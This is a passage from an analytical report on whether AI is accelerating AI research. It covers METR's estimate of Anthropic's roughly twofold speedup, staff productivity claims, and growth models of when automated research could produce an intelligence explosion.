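The hardest thing to measure is whether all this makes AI itself improve faster. In August 2026, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a document about the model's abilities and risks) again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate in that document as at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for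 recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

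They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A rate of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's September finding is therefore closer to METR's headline figure than it seems, since Anthropic asked only about the acceleration due to AI. Still, 1.7 is more than many experts had expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

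Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff using Mythos Preview was about four times.

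Amdahl's law can reconcile a 12-fold gain for employees with a 1.7-fold gain for the company. According to the table, the employees' work would have been 45% of the binding work, and the rest would be things like waiting for experiments to finish. But employees may also overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. If they were only twice as productive, their work would have been 82% of the binding work.

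The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If employees' work was 45% of the binding work, progress could become at most 1.8 times as fast, even if employees were infinitely productive, so almost all the possible gain has already happened. If it was 82%, progress could become up to 5.7 times as fast. A company whose staff exaggerate how much AI helps them may therefore have more room to speed up than one whose staff judge it correctly.

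Some evidence supports the second explanation. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its coarse and badly framed questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. The same doubts apply to calculations that rely on such reports, including Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of how much improvements in AI speed up research.

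Employees could also be right about their own work even if the effect hasn't reached the models yet. If an idea takes six months to reach a finished model, the scores in October largely reflect how people worked in April, when they had weaker tools and reported smaller gains. In that case, progress would speed up further over the following months without any new advance in AI.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

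Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. Suppose the leading company gains 15 points a year on a capability index, while a rival starts 10 points behind and catches up in a year. The rival gains 25 points, 1.7 times the leader's gain, even though the best available AI is improving no faster than before. Naam thinks catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, which fits Naam's explanation. METR offers two other explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

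Companies are also spending more. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. Naam says they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. In the standard growth equation, a company whose research effort went from doubling to tripling every year would eventually progress about 1.6 times as fast, without help from AI.

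METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Higher spending and help from AI also overlap as explanations, because running AI agents costs money. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

METR compared Anthropic's research pace with the company's earlier pace, but without AI, research might have slowed since then as problems got harder. If it would have slowed by a fifth, research that went 1.7 times as fast as before would be about 2.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

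Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended that decision in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised the company would publish its own analysis.

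The redactions matter most for judging what could still hold back progress. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express. But thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly METR could test for a shortage of computing power or any other limit.

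## Whether automated research can outrun the limits

AI is unusual because a better AI system can do more of the research that leads to the next one. This feedback could make up for the extra work that later discoveries take. If it is strong enough, progress will keep getting faster even without more chips or people. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion when AI improves itself, and explosive growth when a whole economy speeds up in the same way.

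### The condition on fixed hardware

Suppose that AI does all AI research and runs on a fixed number of chips, c. Let A be the amount of research each chip can do, which depends on how efficient the software is. Research effort is then c × A, and the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{(cA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = c^{\lambda} \times A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, which multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ. But further improvements are now harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2 to the power β. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power (λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

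The table shows two made-up cases with λ = 0.6. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | 7% faster | 13% slower |
| Doublings after 5 years | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Doublings after 10 years | 16 | 6.6 |
| Doublings after 14 years | 40 | 8.1 |

With β = 0.5, the equation gives an infinitely good technology just before the end of year 15. That is impossible, so some shortage or physical limit would end the acceleration sooner. For the first five years, the two cases look fairly similar and might be impossible to tell apart with noisy data.

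The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling makes progress only 3.5% faster and the equation takes 29 years to reach infinity.

Progress can also be enormous without an explosion, when r is below 1. Suppose that software has been doubling in efficiency once a year, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, progress becomes 16 times faster and then slows by 13% with each doubling, taking almost seven years to return to its old pace. By then the software has doubled about 20 times, compared with seven at the old pace, and is a million times as efficient as at the start.

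### Estimates of r for software

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

The best data come from a chess program called Stockfish. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes how Ege Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The tests run on computers, so this measure of effort counts experiments at least as much as thinking.

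Erdil and colleagues also studied image recognition, linear programming, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and programs that solve logic puzzles. Their central estimates were above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically significant. For each field they had only one average growth rate for the software, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers.

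In a Forethought study of a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly software doubled in efficiency in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. The table gives their range and other published estimates, all of which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Estimated by | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
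|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none | 1–4 |

Most of these values are above 1, but they probably overstate the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware, because researchers had more and more computing power while they made these improvements. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If experiment compute stops growing and r falls to a third of its value, as Ho and Whitfill calculated, every central estimate in the table drops below 1. The method also assumes that a field can absorb any number of researchers, which Trammell disputes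 in his essay for Epoch AI.

Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop needs AI that takes less compute to run, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. The image recognition data measure how much compute it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a model needs.

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.32 for the whole US economy, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 when they repeated the calculation. AI software is therefore a much better candidate for an explosion than research in general.

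AI could also help to improve hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a rough 50% chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating once AI has automated AI research. It gives 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The routes rated more likely to work are also slower, because they require building factories.

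More chips can prevent a slowdown even if r stays below 1. If the number of chips grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of software eventually settles at

$$\text{growth of software} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta-\lambda} \times \text{growth in the number of chips}$$

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, software grows three times as fast as the supply of chips. If the number of chips doubles every year, software doubles three times a year. Progress would be very fast until companies could no longer keep doubling their chips, and then it would slow down.

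### From a software loop to a whole economy

These calculations assume that AI does all the research. If people still do some essential part of it, doubling the efficiency of the software no longer doubles research effort. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this problem in a 2019 model of automation. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth in that model could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research, but bottlenecks could otherwise hold it back.

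Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people have to do the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output rises 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.3, 20-fold if it is 0.5 and 8,000-fold if it is 0.75. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, so the economy would then grow more slowly than it does now.

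In their own model, automation spreads gradually. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They set σ at 0.3 and ran the model with two rates of improvement.

If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the paper's estimate for American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are then 13% higher than with constant growth. (This is lower than the 19% after 40 years that Agrawal and colleagues cite, but the paper is preliminary and its numbers may change.) If machines throughout the economy instead improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, but only if no task permanently needs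 people.

Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a number Φ (phi), which plays the same part as r. It is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{growth of people's productivity} + \dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{growth of the economy}}$$

The automation rate, or how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks, is 1.7% a year in the slow case and 4% in the fast one. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If people's productivity grows 0.5% a year and the economy grows 3%, Φ is about 1 in the slow case (0.95 in the full model) and about 2 in the fast one.

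So the slow case is only just below the threshold. With σ = 0.5, which Benjamin Jones prefers for research, and the other numbers unchanged, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode even if automation continued at its past pace. But it would take a very long time. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the wait, in which g is the growth rate at the start:

$$\text{years until the explosion} = \frac{1}{(\Phi-1) \times g}$$

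With Φ = 1.3 and initial growth of 2% a year, an explosion takes about 170 years. With Φ = 1.05, it takes 1,000. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, for which the formula gives 23 years, although the full simulation takes about 40. For the software loop on fixed hardware, λ − β replaces Φ − 1 in the formula. If software triples in efficiency every year, its growth rate g is 1.1, so even a λ − β of 0.1 gives an explosion in nine years. Because software starts with such fast growth, it can explode within a decade even if it only narrowly passes the threshold, while an economy that narrowly passed it would take centuries.

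This explains much of the difference between Jones and Tonetti's results and those of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model several research sectors that make each other more productive, in an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, an explosion occurs within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They say that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough.

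Jones and Tonetti's fast case supports that last claim, since growth explodes in it even with a σ of 0.3. The disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research at the start, while Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over a few more tasks each year.

Both starting points are open to criticism. Sceptics doubt full automation of software research more than any other step, and the six years do not include the time needed to reach it. The 2060 date in Jones and Tonetti's fast case is not a forecast, because that case has the economy already growing by 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the real rate.

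Jones and Tonetti's slow case depends on a weak measurement, which they call "heroic." To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list 150 tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how fast machines outpaced people in American business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Bayesian Investor's objection that AI is far more general than past machines applies here too.

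In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, whether some tasks will always need people makes little difference for the next 75 years. The paths are almost identical with 3% of tasks permanently left to people, with none, and with a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

### The threshold in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up its own development enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. Their loop has three links. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating if the three effects multiply to more than 1:

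$$r \times \left(\text{growth in effort per point of capability}\right) \times \left(\text{points of capability per unit of growth in efficiency}\right) > 1$$

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set r to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled every year. They estimate from past models that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. With r = 1, tripling efficiency again at the same pace takes three times as much research effort, so the seven extra points must triple that effort. Each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%, or about 17% if the gains compound from one point to the next.

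They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. A 9% gain per point, compounded over those 16 points, gives the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

This is a very rough estimate. The staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and probably overestimated their gain. Their figure also covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If people's work has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. METR's study of Anthropic suggests a similarly low figure. It implies that AI contributed a 1.7-fold speedup, which is 3% per point over the same 16 points if λ = 1, and 6% if λ = 0.6.

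But the recent gain per point may be much larger than the average since February 2025. If research productivity stayed flat over the first eight points and quadrupled over the next eight, the recent gain was 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is rising. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, which would just reach the threshold if spread over 16 points. But that model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would make the gain per point smaller.

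The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how much that range matters if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% gain would already be enough. However, some of the estimates cover only the first stage of training, while the tenfold figure covers every improvement a company makes to its software. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would make r lower and the required gain higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

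A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. Suppose that half the cost of training a model comes from a part that AI is good at improving, and half from a part that only people can improve. Even if AI reduces the cost of its part to nothing, the total cost falls only by half, and further progress depends on people. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect the largest early gains where AI can check its own results with few resources, as when it makes a model run faster on the same chips. Some of those gains are tightly limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

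A METR experiment by Cunningham and others supports his view that agents soon run out of improvements they can find. It compared the cost of using people and agents to speed up NanoGPT's training. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results came from a single run.

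Cunningham and colleagues also list obstacles outside the laboratory. The economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments, and some improvements depend on data that companies cannot easily produce. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A loop that needed no additional chips could continue without those projects, but AI progress has so far relied on a rapidly growing supply of them.

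### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

The standard growth equation adds up research effort as if all researchers were interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the same assumption, a company could make up for an AI's lack of ability by running more copies.

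Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per chip. The table shows how much total research effort rises, compared with people alone, if σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips do the work of 10 human workforces | 100 workforces | 1,000 workforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
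| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it 100 times as efficient hardly helps, because people cannot keep up with the other half. If the chips can do the work of only ten human workforces, raising AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% does not help either, because the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough, so each has its own version of r:

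$$r_E = \frac{\text{growth of efficiency}}{\text{growth of research effort}}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\text{rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks}}{(1-\sigma) \times \text{growth of research effort}}$$

Both figures have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur in the model. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency estimate means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. Lowering the 1.07 by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

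The capability estimate is indirect, because no company has published a full list of its research tasks and who can do them. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds in half of its attempts, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much research work consists of tasks longer than the time horizon, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

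These numbers probably overstate how fast AI is taking over real research. They imply that the share of work left to people falls by about 92% a year, including the effect of more computing power. By Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell from just over 99% in February 2026 to 74% in August, a decline of about 44% a year. If we use that rate in Tadepalli's formula and keep his other numbers, the capability figure falls from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. This check is also rough, because AI may be able to do tasks that Anthropic has not yet let it lead, and the share it led was growing quickly during those six months.

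Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, the range of tasks AI could do grew fast enough but its efficiency improved too slowly, and in 7%, the reverse happened. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are weak and come from different periods.

He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower of the two values in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress also affected the outcome most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. One estimate, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance, is that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2.6-fold gain over 11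 years from improvements that help small and large models equally.

The model leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of it could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held. On the other hand, the model always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a cheaper way of doing the same task. If such judgement lets AI make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make, progress could accelerate more than the model allows.
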